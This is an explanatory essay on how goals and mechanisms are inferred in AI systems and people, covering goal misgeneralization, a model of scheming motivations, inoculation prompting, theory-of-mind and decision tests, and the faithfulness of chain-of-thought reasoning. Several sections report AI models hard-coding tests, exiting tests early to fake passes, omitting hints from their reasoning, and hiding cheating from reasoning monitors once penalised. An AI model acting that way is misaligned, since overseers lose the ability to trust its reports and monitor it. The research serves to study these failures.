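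A success test would have been misleading here, because a character heading right often runs into the coin without looking for it. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the usual way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The network may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that a network trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. Fewer mechanisms succeed when conditions vary more, as cowbirds and geese also illustrate.

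"Go right" is only one description of what the network learned. It might have been heading for the tall, left-facing wall at the end of every level, though further tests favoured "go right". In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded a network for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The training had not determined whether the network should pursue colour or shape. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions and the part that estimated future rewards learned different substitutes for the coin, so it may be a mistake to look for one goal in the whole network.

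*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Some researchers attribute a goal to a system whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour, while others look for an internal state that corresponds to the goal. The CoinRun result does not depend on which approach is correct, because "it wants the coin" and "it wants to go right" predict different behaviour when the coin moves, and the second prediction is more accurate. In this respect the case is easier than that of the irrational chess players, whose possible goals fitted every move they could make.

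Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris applied similar reasoning to more capable systems in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay of December 2025. In their model, a pattern of computation inside an AI system gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. They imagine a network that writes computer code and earns reward for passing tests and for pleasing an automatic judge. At least three kinds of motivation would earn the maximum:

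- The system may seek reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as being the version that the company releases.
- It may want something that it can get only after release, such as long-term power, and earn reward as a means to that end. The essay calls such a system a schemer.
- It may have a collection of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when there are tests and pleasing the judge when there is a judge, that add up to the same behaviour.

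All three systems would write the same code in training but could behave very differently after release. The motivation the developers intended may not be among the three. If a test contains a mistake, a system that tries to write good code will fail it, but one that tries to pass tests will not.

The essay uses considerations other than reward to choose between the three. Seeking reward or power might be simpler to represent than a long list of narrow motivations. Many long-term aims are possible, which could make a schemer more likely, but a schemer also has to spend time working out that reward serves its aim. The text a model first learned from also matters, as does the order of events in training. A system that was penalised early for cheating may never try a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. The essay gives no numbers for these considerations, and some point in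 opposite directions, so it is more useful as a list of possibilities than as a forecast.

Developers can also run experiments, such as credibly offering a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that seeks reward would accept, whereas one that mainly wants the company to release it would refuse, to avoid suspicion. As with the warbler kept under lamps, the test separates two causes that normally occur together. But a schemer would also have a reason to refuse, so a refusal would not show that the system was harmless.

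In the essay, saying that a system has a motivation means modelling its inputs and outputs, and does not imply that anything inside the system is structured like a motivation or a belief. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the model omits an important influence, the effect of a system's own reflection on what it wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that the assumptions that make reward-seeking plausible also make several related motivations plausible.

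### The same answers with different instructions

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) showed in *Inoculation Prompting* that what a language model learns from an answer depends on what the model was asked. They used supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers, instead of reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the answers were programs that cheated by hard-coding the expected result of the one test shown in the question, so they passed that test but failed on other inputs. A model trained on these answers also cheated on new problems.

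The researchers then trained the same model on the same cheating programs, but added an instruction to each question asking for code that worked only on the given test. When they removed the instruction and set new problems, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often than the model trained without the instruction. With two of the four instructions they tried, it even did better than it had before the training, despite learning only from cheating programs. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse, so the benefit did not come just from changing the wording between training and testing.

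They got similar results with other habits. One model learned from restaurant reviews in which every review that mentioned the ambiance had a high score. Asking it during training to give such reviews higher scores made it less likely to rely on ambiance later. Another model learned from conversations in which the user's answer to an arithmetic problem was always right, and it began agreeing with users who were wrong. Telling it during training that the user was correct reduced this effect. Small changes in the wording of the instruction could matter, though. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

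In each pair of experiments, the objective rewarded the model for producing the same answers to different questions. A cheating program is evidence that the model tends to cheat if nobody asked for it, but that the model tends to follow instructions if somebody did. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the instruction to cheat prevents the model from learning to cheat unasked. In support of this, the instructions that most strongly produced the bad behaviour before training generally worked best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could measure one.

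This would make sense if a model learns what sort of character would give such an answer. Anthropic has proposed that a language model learns from text to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant that users talk to. On this view, someone who cheats when asked is a more obliging character than someone who cheats unasked. But the experiments measured only the models' behaviour, and a simpler explanation is that the models learned to connect cheating with the instruction. Anthropic considers it an open question whether later training gives models goals beyond those of the characters they simulate.

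If the model has learned such a connection, other wording might bring the bad behaviour back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result in a related case. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. To try to prevent this, the researchers told each of eight copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it was a malicious, evil assistant while training it on insecure code. The models still gave harmful answers under various other instructions, including a harmless one. A developer who tested them without those instructions could have concluded that the method had worked.

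## Tests comparing language models with people

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *COGGYM* that language models released up to April 2026 came close to full marks on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming. But these tests measure whether a model succeeds, so a high score is little evidence that the model resembles people. To compare a model with people, researchers need tests that score its responses against what people do, including their mistakes.

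### False-belief tests

The best-known comparisons concern theory of mind. In a typical test of false belief, Anne moves Sally's marble from a basket to a box while Sally is out, and the subject has to say where Sally will look. In another version, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the subject has to say what someone who has only read the label thinks is inside.

In a 2024 study, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave tests of both kinds to 11 language models. GPT-4 solved 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either a theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the tests do not measure theory of mind in people.

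Tomer Ullman had already responded to an early version of this work in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag was made of transparent plastic, so anyone could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, an earlier model, still answered that the person would believe the bag held chocolate. It seemed to have learned how such stories usually go, without keeping track of what the person could see.

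James Strachan and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2024, in which GPT-4 did as well as people or better on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. Keller and Eisenmann note the objection that many of the test items came from earlier publications, so they may have been in the model's training data.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers who disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind were largely answering different questions. Those who say models have one mostly mean that models give the same answers as people, while those who deny it mostly mean that models compute those answers differently. Both can be right, just as a decimal and a binary cash register can reach the same total by different methods.

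Hu and colleagues compare the tests with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If it touches its forehead, psychologists take this as a sign that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but its success would not show that the test is useless for children.

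To find out whether a model understands other minds by the same computation as people, researchers also need to know what computation people use, and psychologists disagree about this. People may reason from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or judge someone's mental state fairly directly from what they see. A model could match one of these accounts and not the others.

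Ullman's alterations are better evidence about computation than the original tests, because tracking what a person can see and following the usual plot give different answers when the bag is transparent. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) describes later work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues, who automated the search for such alterations by generating stories that varied who entered, left, talked and moved things. On stories selected to be hard for the models, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was never right.

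Those figures do not show how often the models would fail on an ordinary story, because the way the stories were selected favoured failures. Adults also sometimes get altered stories wrong, and a story in which characters repeatedly come and go tests memory and general reasoning as well as theory of mind. So the failures are good evidence that these models lacked a reliable method, but weaker evidence that people have a quite different one.

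Sahin and colleagues then examined how a model passes such tests. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model whose internal activity anyone can inspect. It has 1,920 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. They ran the model on pairs of stories, copied one head's output from the first story into the model's run on the second, and measured how much the answer changed.

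Two largely separate groups of heads were mainly responsible for the model's answers. Heads in the middle layers responded when a belief no longer matched the world, and heads in later layers then retrieved the old or the new location as the answer. The middle group was not specific to beliefs, since it responded in the same way to stories about a photograph taken before an object moved and to a few lines of computer code. In Python, the command `b = a.copy()` makes *b* keep the old values when *a* changes, whereas `b = a` makes *b* change too.

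The signal also worked across tasks. When the researchers took it from the photograph stories and added it to the belief stories, it shifted the model's answers slightly more than the belief stories' own signal did. The belief signal transferred less well to code, where it had 36% of the effect of the code signal.

These results make it unlikely that the model simply remembers how the story of Sally and Anne ends, since Python code has no such plot. They also suggest a difference from people. In brain-imaging studies, the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, maps or signs, although some researchers dispute how specific this region is. The comparison is rough, because Sahin and colleagues looked for what the tasks share and leave open that the model also has a mechanism for beliefs alone, and people may have a general mechanism alongside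 the specialised region.

### A model trained on human choices

Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a model called Centaur to predict what people do in psychological experiments, and published the work in *Nature* in 2025. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) describes how Centaur works and criticises the claims made for it.

Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in experiments. They used Psych-101, a dataset of written transcripts from 160 experiments, with more than ten million decisions on matters such as memory, gambling and learning. Each transcript follows one participant through a whole session. The researchers kept Llama's original weights fixed and trained only a small number of new ones.

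One of the experiments, the two-step task, shows what a good prediction requires. A player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet 30% of the time. On the planet, the player picks one of two aliens, who may give the player treasure. The chance that each alien gives treasure changes slowly.

Suppose a rocket goes to the planet it rarely visits and the player finds treasure there. A player who just repeats what worked will take the same rocket again, while one who uses knowledge of the routes will switch, because the other rocket is more likely to go back to that planet. This difference makes the task a signature test of the two ways of learning. People do some of each, in proportions that vary from person to person.

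Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on choices by people whose data was not used to train it, and on a version of the task with magic carpets instead of rockets. The error is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Giving two options equal probability results in an error of 0.693.

| Predicting choices in the magic-carpet task | Average error | Equivalent probability per choice |
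|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
| Standard psychological model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without the extra training | 0.63 | 53% |
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50% |

When Centaur played the game itself, it also showed much the same spread between repeating what worked and using the routes as people do. Binz and colleagues reported that the extra training made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of people's brain activity. They presented Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

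Da Pelo and colleagues object that the training rewarded agreement with human choices, so agreement is to be expected whatever the mechanism. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding from human-level performance that a system computes as humans do. To support the objection, they tested whether general models could predict choices in the two-step task nearly as well without training on Psych-101. They gave five models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a description of the task's reward scheme. Each model answered 150 times for each of 300 human decisions, and they used the share of answers that matched the person's choice as the model's probability for that choice.

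The errors ranged from 0.54 to 0.58, lower than the standard psychological model's and close to Centaur's 0.51. Four of the five errors were significantly higher than Centaur's by an approximate test. The researchers had to estimate the spread of Centaur's errors and used a different method to obtain the probabilities, so they treat the comparison as descriptive.

Another result makes the experiment less persuasive. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed information about the reward on the current trial, the error rose to 0.669 for one model and 0.688 for another, close to the error expected from guessing. A person playing the game learns the reward only after choosing. Most of the general models' success therefore came from information specific to the task, which may have given them an advantage over both the players and Centaur. Their good fit shows that a system can get near Centaur's score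 by other means, but not that it can do so under the same conditions.

Da Pelo and colleagues also scored Centaur against a list of mechanisms that people are thought to use in the task. They gave it no credit for learning from each reward, because its weights stay fixed during the game, or for combining the rockets' routes with the value of each planet, because it has no explicit component for this. But a network with fixed weights can still respond to earlier rewards, which are in the transcript it receives as input, and it might calculate each rocket's value somewhere in its internal activity. The design alone can't rule this out, so the scoring doesn't show that Centaur lacks these mechanisms. The critics are still right that Centaur's predictions don't establish that it uses a human mechanism.

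Centaur is unusual in having been trained to predict people's behaviour. Wu and colleagues measured how well ordinary models match people across 258 experiments from 100 papers, on subjects such as moral judgement, language, and cause and effect. They gave 50 models the same instructions and materials as the original participants. For each experiment, they calculated *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 if the model's average answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 if the two are unrelated.

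The best model reached an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.59 on text experiments and 0.43 on video experiments. To estimate the highest score a model could reasonably reach, the researchers compared one half of the participants with the other, which gave 0.93 for text and 0.92 for video. Larger models matched people better, but this match improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and programming.

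The models do not seem to have differed from people because they were more accurate. In the 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini also tended to resemble people more in the experiments where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs. Many of the other questions, such as how much blame someone deserves, have no correct answer. Wu and colleagues also found no evidence that the human data was at fault. When they repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, the new answers matched the original ones with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

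The same model could fit one experiment almost perfectly and another hardly at all, sometimes within a single paper, and averaging obscures this variation. To learn about mechanism, researchers have to look at the pattern of results within an experiment.

### The same choices for different reasons

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for such a pattern in shopping decisions. People are more willing to pay for quality when they think of a purchase as a treat than as a chore. According to a recent theory in economics, the setting leads shoppers to place a purchase in a category, and the category changes how much weight they give to price and quality.

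Suppose a standard jar of jam costs £3 and scores 50 for quality, while a fancy jar costs £5 and scores 70. A shopper who values each quality point at 8 pence would pay £1.60 more for the fancy jar, which is less than the £2 difference in price. In an organic farm shop, the same shopper might value each point at 12 pence, and would then pay up to £2.40 more and buy the fancy jar.

A much cruder rule would lead to the same purchase. Being in the farm shop might add £1 to the value of anything fancy, making the jar worth an extra £2.60. To tell the two rules apart, an experimenter can improve the fancy jam by another 10 points. Under the first rule, that improvement is worth 80 pence in an ordinary setting and £1.20 in the farm shop, but under the cruder rule it is worth 80 pence in both.

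Sun and colleagues gave 12 models choices between a standard and a premium version of 100 kinds of product. They varied the prices and descriptions, and introduced each choice with a sentence that suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium product more often when the sentence suggested a treat, as people do, and on average the models chose it more than twice as often.

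Sun and colleagues could measure the weights on price and quality in ten of the models, each with five kinds of introduction. Only 26% of these 50 combinations showed what the theory predicts for people, with less sensitivity to price and more to quality when the purchase was a treat. If coin tosses had decided the directions, about a quarter would have matched the prediction. In 62%, only one weight moved in the predicted direction, and in the remaining 12% both moved the wrong way.

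The models' choices were systematic. All the models preferred lower prices and higher quality in both settings, and the introductions had the most effect on products that were not clearly either treats or necessities. In a neutral question, models chose the premium product 74% of the time when eight earlier examples in the text all suggested treats, and 49% of the time when all eight suggested practical purchases. So the models may well sort purchases into categories, as the theory says people do, but use the categories differently.

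Four of the models could also reason in writing before they chose. When they did, all four changed their weights as people are supposed to, but only when the introduction was close to an instruction on how to think about the purchase. With the other introductions, the results were inconsistent.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. They point out that the mismatch in weights is stronger evidence for this than the match in choices is against it. Many mechanisms would make a shopper buy fancier jam in a farm shop, but far fewer would also change the two weights the way they change in people, so a system that lacks this pattern probably lacks those mechanisms.

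A mismatch between models and people does not necessarily mean that they use different mechanisms. Sun and colleagues compared the models with a theory's predictions and with earlier studies, but did not put their own questions to people. If the theory is wrong about people, the models may have departed from the theory without departing from human behaviour. Two shoppers can also use the same rule and choose differently because one has more money or cares less about jam. A difference in choices is therefore weak evidence of a different mechanism. A difference in how the weights respond to the setting is stronger evidence, but some people may also depart from the average human pattern.

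### Response times and the length of reasoning

Response times are harder to compare than choices because a computer's speed depends mostly on its hardware. Researchers therefore need to compare human response times with some other quantity in the model.

People take longer over a choice when the options are more evenly balanced. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty accounted for human response times better than the standard psychological models did. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this adds nothing new, because any model that predicts how often people choose each option will also predict which choices are evenly balanced, and hence which ones are slow.

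In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that reasoning models tend to write more before answering problems that take people longer. This is more interesting than the result for Centaur, because nobody had trained the models to match human choices or times on those problems.

In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) question whether the length of a model's reasoning corresponds to human effort, as such comparisons assume. They argue that length can depend on the style or format a model has learned to use. The written steps may also not be what produced the answer, which the model may have reached before writing them. Even when length reflects effort, two systems can find the same problems hard but solve them by different procedures.

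Adding longer numbers takes more steps in decimal and in binary, so the number of steps in either cash register would correlate strongly with the time people need. A better test uses problems on which the procedures differ. In decimal, 17 + 25 requires a carry and 12 + 25 does not. In binary, both sums require two carries. A person who adds in columns should therefore be slower on 17 + 25, and so should a decimal machine that needs an extra step to carry, but a binary machine should not. Agreement between people and models on pairs like this would be much better evidence of a shared procedure than a general tendency to spend longer on harder problems.

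### When a failure comes from the test

A language model may have an ability but fail a test of it because of how researchers presented the task. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for ignoring this possibility and concluding that the model lacks the ability. The paper distinguishes performance, how well a system does, from competence, its capacity to do well under fair conditions. A student who knows the subject may fail an exam out of nerves, and one who knows nothing may pass by cheating. Researchers who study people allow for both cases, but Millière and Rathkopf think that those who study language models mostly consider only the second.

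Animal researchers have also mistaken poor performance on a test for a missing ability. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe an example in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, a test of whether dogs can keep track of an object they cannot see. An experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward in the new place and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs do badly on this test, and researchers at first concluded that they cannot follow hidden objects. Researchers later found that the container distracts the dogs, and other tests suggest that dogs can follow hidden objects.

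Some tests of models contain a similar distraction. A researcher testing whether a model is sensitive to grammar can ask it which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". But the model then also has to judge the sentences and report its judgement. The researcher can instead measure the probability the model assigns to each sentence. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that this direct method often gives better results.

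People may also get more help than models. In one study, people outperformed models on sentences with several nested clauses, where the verb has to agree with a distant subject. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples before the questions, the models did as well as people or better.

The way a model receives text can also make a test misleading. Language models process text as tokens, which may contain several digits, so in the sum 100,100,100 + 999,999 the tokens of the two numbers may not line up. Voudouris and colleagues report that models do much better when the digits are grouped from the right, as people group them with commas. A researcher who did not know this might conclude that the models cannot add.

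A model may also fail a test because it has to answer at once, but succeed when it can write out the steps, just as a person may need a pencil. Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate the effect with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They asked it to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in mason jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. The model rated "jars" as more likely after a few rounds of processing, but switched to the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds.

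In other cases the obstacle is inside the network. Researchers have trained small networks to do clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2. A network can develop a general method while it still holds answers it memorised earlier, and these interfere with its work on new problems until further training removes them. Someone who saw only the wrong answers would miss the general method. Millière and Rathkopf argue that the method counts as an ability even though it is easily disrupted, because it is a separate part of the network that researchers can isolate.

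Explanations of this kind are hard to refute if researchers use them after every failure. A dispute about analogy problems shows what else is needed to support them. In one such problem, *abc* changes to *abd*, so *pqrs* should change to *pqrt*. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell posed problems like this using an alphabet with the letters reordered. People did about as well as with the normal alphabet, but the GPT models tested did much worse, which Lewis and Mitchell took as a sign that the models lacked a general grasp of analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new problems require counting along the reordered alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running a computer program.

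If their explanation is right, help with counting should restore a model's performance, unless the model lacks a grasp of analogy. The explanation for long numbers has already passed a similar test, since changing how the digits were grouped improved the results.

Millière and Rathkopf mainly ask whether a model has an ability at all, and they warn against dismissing an ability because the model exercises it differently from people. Auxiliary oversight matters for a slightly different reason when the question is whether a model reasons as people do. A failure caused by the grouping of digits reflects a real difference in how the problem reaches models and people, but both might still solve it by similar steps once they have it.

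### When a success comes from the test

A model may also do well on a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Most obviously, the test and its answers may have been in the training data. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, adds that a model may be able to piece together the answer from similar questions without having seen the exact one. Hu and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call "training away". When researchers publish a problem that a model gets wrong, the developer may use it to train the next version. That version then passes, even though it may still solve such problems in the same way.

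Wu and colleagues checked for contamination by showing models the materials of published experiments and asking for each paper's title. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title in 29 of 175 cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 5. But Gemini did not match people significantly better on experiments whose paper titles it recalled more accurately. This makes it less likely that memory of the papers explains the results, although a model might have learned a paper's findings without being able to name it.

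A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from the way it would in ordinary use.

Voudouris and colleagues propose that AI researchers adopt the habits that animal psychologists developed after Clever Hans, above all listing other ways a subject could have succeeded and then testing for them. One of their examples is image-recognition networks. Some identify objects more accurately than people do, but can fail when an image is changed in ways no person would notice. They had come to rely on superficial features such as texture, which worked for the original test images.

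Mitchell recommends learning from research on infants too, and describes a dispute that began in 2007. Babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while another puppet helped it up or a third pushed it down. The babies then nearly always reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies preferred helpful behaviour. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climber bounced up and down at the top of the hill only in the scenes with the helper. When this group moved the bouncing to the scenes with the puppet that pushed the climber down, the babies preferred that puppet instead. The original team challenged that result, and in 2024 a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no preference for the helper. Mitchell considers such exchanges common in psychology but rare in the testing of AI.

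Mitchell's own group tested the same suspicion with a set of puzzles called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked people and three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, to state the rule as well as produce the grid. People stated the intended rule for about 90% of the grids they got right, compared with about 70% for the models. In the other cases, the models gave a rule that did not fit the examples, or one that fitted them without using the idea the puzzle was meant to test. Counting correct grids would not have revealed this difference, but the comparison assumes that people and models can state the rules they actually used.

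## What people and models say about their own reasoning

When someone explains how they reached an answer, the explanation is itself behaviour, and the process that produces it may differ from the process it describes.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected cases in which people seemed to be wrong about why they had done something. In one, shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

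Nisbett and Wilson also discussed a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. One solution is to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as if by accident so that it swung, and many of them found the solution within a minute. Most did not mention the swinging cord when they explained how they found it. One participant, a professor of psychology, said the idea had come with an image of monkeys swinging from trees.

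Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no access to the processes behind their judgements and that, when asked for a reason, they work out what would plausibly cause such behaviour. As evidence, they reported that outsiders who only read a description of an experiment tended to guess the same influences that participants had reported. On this view, people are often right about their reasons because the plausible cause is often the real one, but they know it in much the same way an observer would.

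These experiments show more about groups than about individuals. In another, people memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and then had to name a detergent, and the pair made them more likely to say "Tide". Across several such pairs, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20%. People explained their answers by saying, for example, that their mother used Tide. But if 10% would have given the expected answer anyway, about half of those who gave it after learning the pairs may have been right to deny that the pairs influenced them.

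Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to catch individual errors in people's explanations of their choices. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, or 26% including those where they said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made. One said they liked the woman's earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none. The researchers found no difference between these explanations and explanations of real choices in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

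This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people can give a confident, detailed explanation without drawing on any memory of their reason. It is weaker evidence about ordinary choices, in which nobody misleads the person about what they chose. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an interviewer helped some participants describe carefully how they had chosen. Those participants noticed the switch 80% of the time, so people may remember more about their choices than they usually report.

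### Thinking aloud

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can say what they are attending to while they are attending to it. They concluded that researchers should ask people to speak their thoughts during a task rather than explain them.

One person adding 17 and 25 aloud might say "seven and five, twelve, carry one", while another might say "twenty and twenty-two". Both will answer 42, but their intermediate results differ, and a researcher can check those results against other evidence, such as response times.

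The method works only if people speak during the task, or straight after a short one, before they forget, and if they are thinking of something they can put into words. An adult who remembers that 7 + 5 is 12, for example, has nothing to report about how the 12 came to mind. Asking people for reasons can also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) combined 94 studies and found that just thinking aloud hardly affected people's accuracy, though it could slow them down, whereas asking them to explain themselves tended to make them more accurate.

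The two positions are largely compatible, because Nisbett and Wilson had mostly asked people afterwards about influences they had never paid attention to. A shopper who thought aloud might mention looking at the right-hand stockings last, but she would not mention that this made them seem better, because she never had that thought.

### What written reasoning records

Many language models now write text of this sort, often called chain of thought, before they answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to showing one's working. It can play a larger part in reaching the answer than speech does for a person thinking aloud, because every token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that has written "7 + 5 = 12, carry 1" can use the 1 when it adds the tens, so it doesn't have to work out the whole sum at once.

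Researchers can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by altering the text. Suppose the model is adding two numbers that come to 42, and they change "carry 1" to "carry 0". A model that depends on the text should answer 32, while one that had already worked out the sum will still answer 42. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task.

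Even when the answer depends on the text, the text records only part of the computation. If a model has 100,000 tokens to choose from, each choice can convey at most log<sub>2</sub> 100,000, or about 17 bits. While the network processes that token, a single layer might hold 4,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits in total, and the network can reuse this activity when it produces later tokens. A model can therefore use intermediate results that it never writes down. Some designs let a model do this more. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the written sequence.

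Text can also describe a procedure that the system does not use. If the maker of the table of 10,000 sums added a line about carrying beside each entry, the machine would print a correct explanation of column addition without carrying a digit.

### Hints that models leave out

Researchers test whether models' explanations leave out things that affect their answers using much the same method as Maier did with the cord. They give the model a cue, check that it changes the answer, and see whether the explanation mentions it.

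Miles Turpin and colleagues tested explanations from GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude in 2023. In one experiment, they put worked examples before each question and ordered the options so that the right answer in every example was A. The models then chose A too often, and their explanations made the choice look reasonable. One question was whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the eighteen". Without the biased examples, the model correctly connected the phrase with the 18-yard box in football. With them, it wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the bias.

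Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two that did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A, and looked at the cases where the hint led the model to switch to the suggested answer. Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. According to 科学なるほど新聞's *AIの「考え中」の文* (2026), a Japanese guide to this research, Claude's reasoning was on average about 1.4 times as long when it did not mention the hint, and often went through the options one by one in a roundabout way. Claude was therefore not leaving out the hint merely to be brief.

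A model may also switch to the hinted answer by chance, just as some people would have said "Tide" anyway. Suppose it switches to the hinted answer on 20 questions out of 100 and to each of the other wrong answers on 2. Then about 2 of the 20 switches probably happened by chance, and in those cases the model's explanation is not incomplete for leaving out the hint. Chen and colleagues corrected their rates for this.

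*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger test on 12 models, with a much higher average rate of disclosure. A Claude Sonnet model classified the written reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek R1's rate was 74.8%, almost twice its rate in the earlier study.

That difference for R1 is a reason not to read the rates as fixed properties of models, and so is the effect of the scoring. A second method gave an average of 82.6% on the same material. It even reversed the order of two related models:

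| Share of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint | OLMo-3-7B-Think | OLMo-3.1-32B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet as judge | 56.9% | 81.0% |
| Second method | 80.2% | 71.9% |

Researchers have to decide what counts as acknowledging a hint. A model might mention that a professor favours A and then argue for A on other grounds. Judges could disagree about whether this is disclosure, because the model never says it relied on the professor.

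All these studies show that written reasoning can omit a cause of the answer, but not that the steps it includes are false. A model might rule out two of four options with the arguments it writes down, then use the hint to choose between the other two. Its account of ruling out the first two would then be accurate. Or it might choose the hinted answer at once and then write a case for it. The long texts in which Claude went through the options are consistent with either process.

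### When training changes the text

The ultimate explanation of a model's written reasoning is what training rewarded. If training rewards only correct answers, it favours whatever text helps the model reach them, whether or not that text describes the rest of the computation. If the reward also depends on how the reasoning looks, training also favours text that the grader scores highly.

In 2025, OpenAI studied some of its models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks by leaving a test early in a way that made it look like a pass. According to 科学なるほど新聞, a monitoring system that saw only the model's actions caught about 60% of these cheats, and one that also read the written reasoning caught 95%, so the reasoning was useful evidence of what the model was doing. But when the researchers trained a model with a penalty for reasoning about cheating, it went on cheating, though less often,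 and stopped writing about it.

Google did something similar by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that applied a penalty for reward hacks, which are ways to score well without doing the task as intended, to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026).

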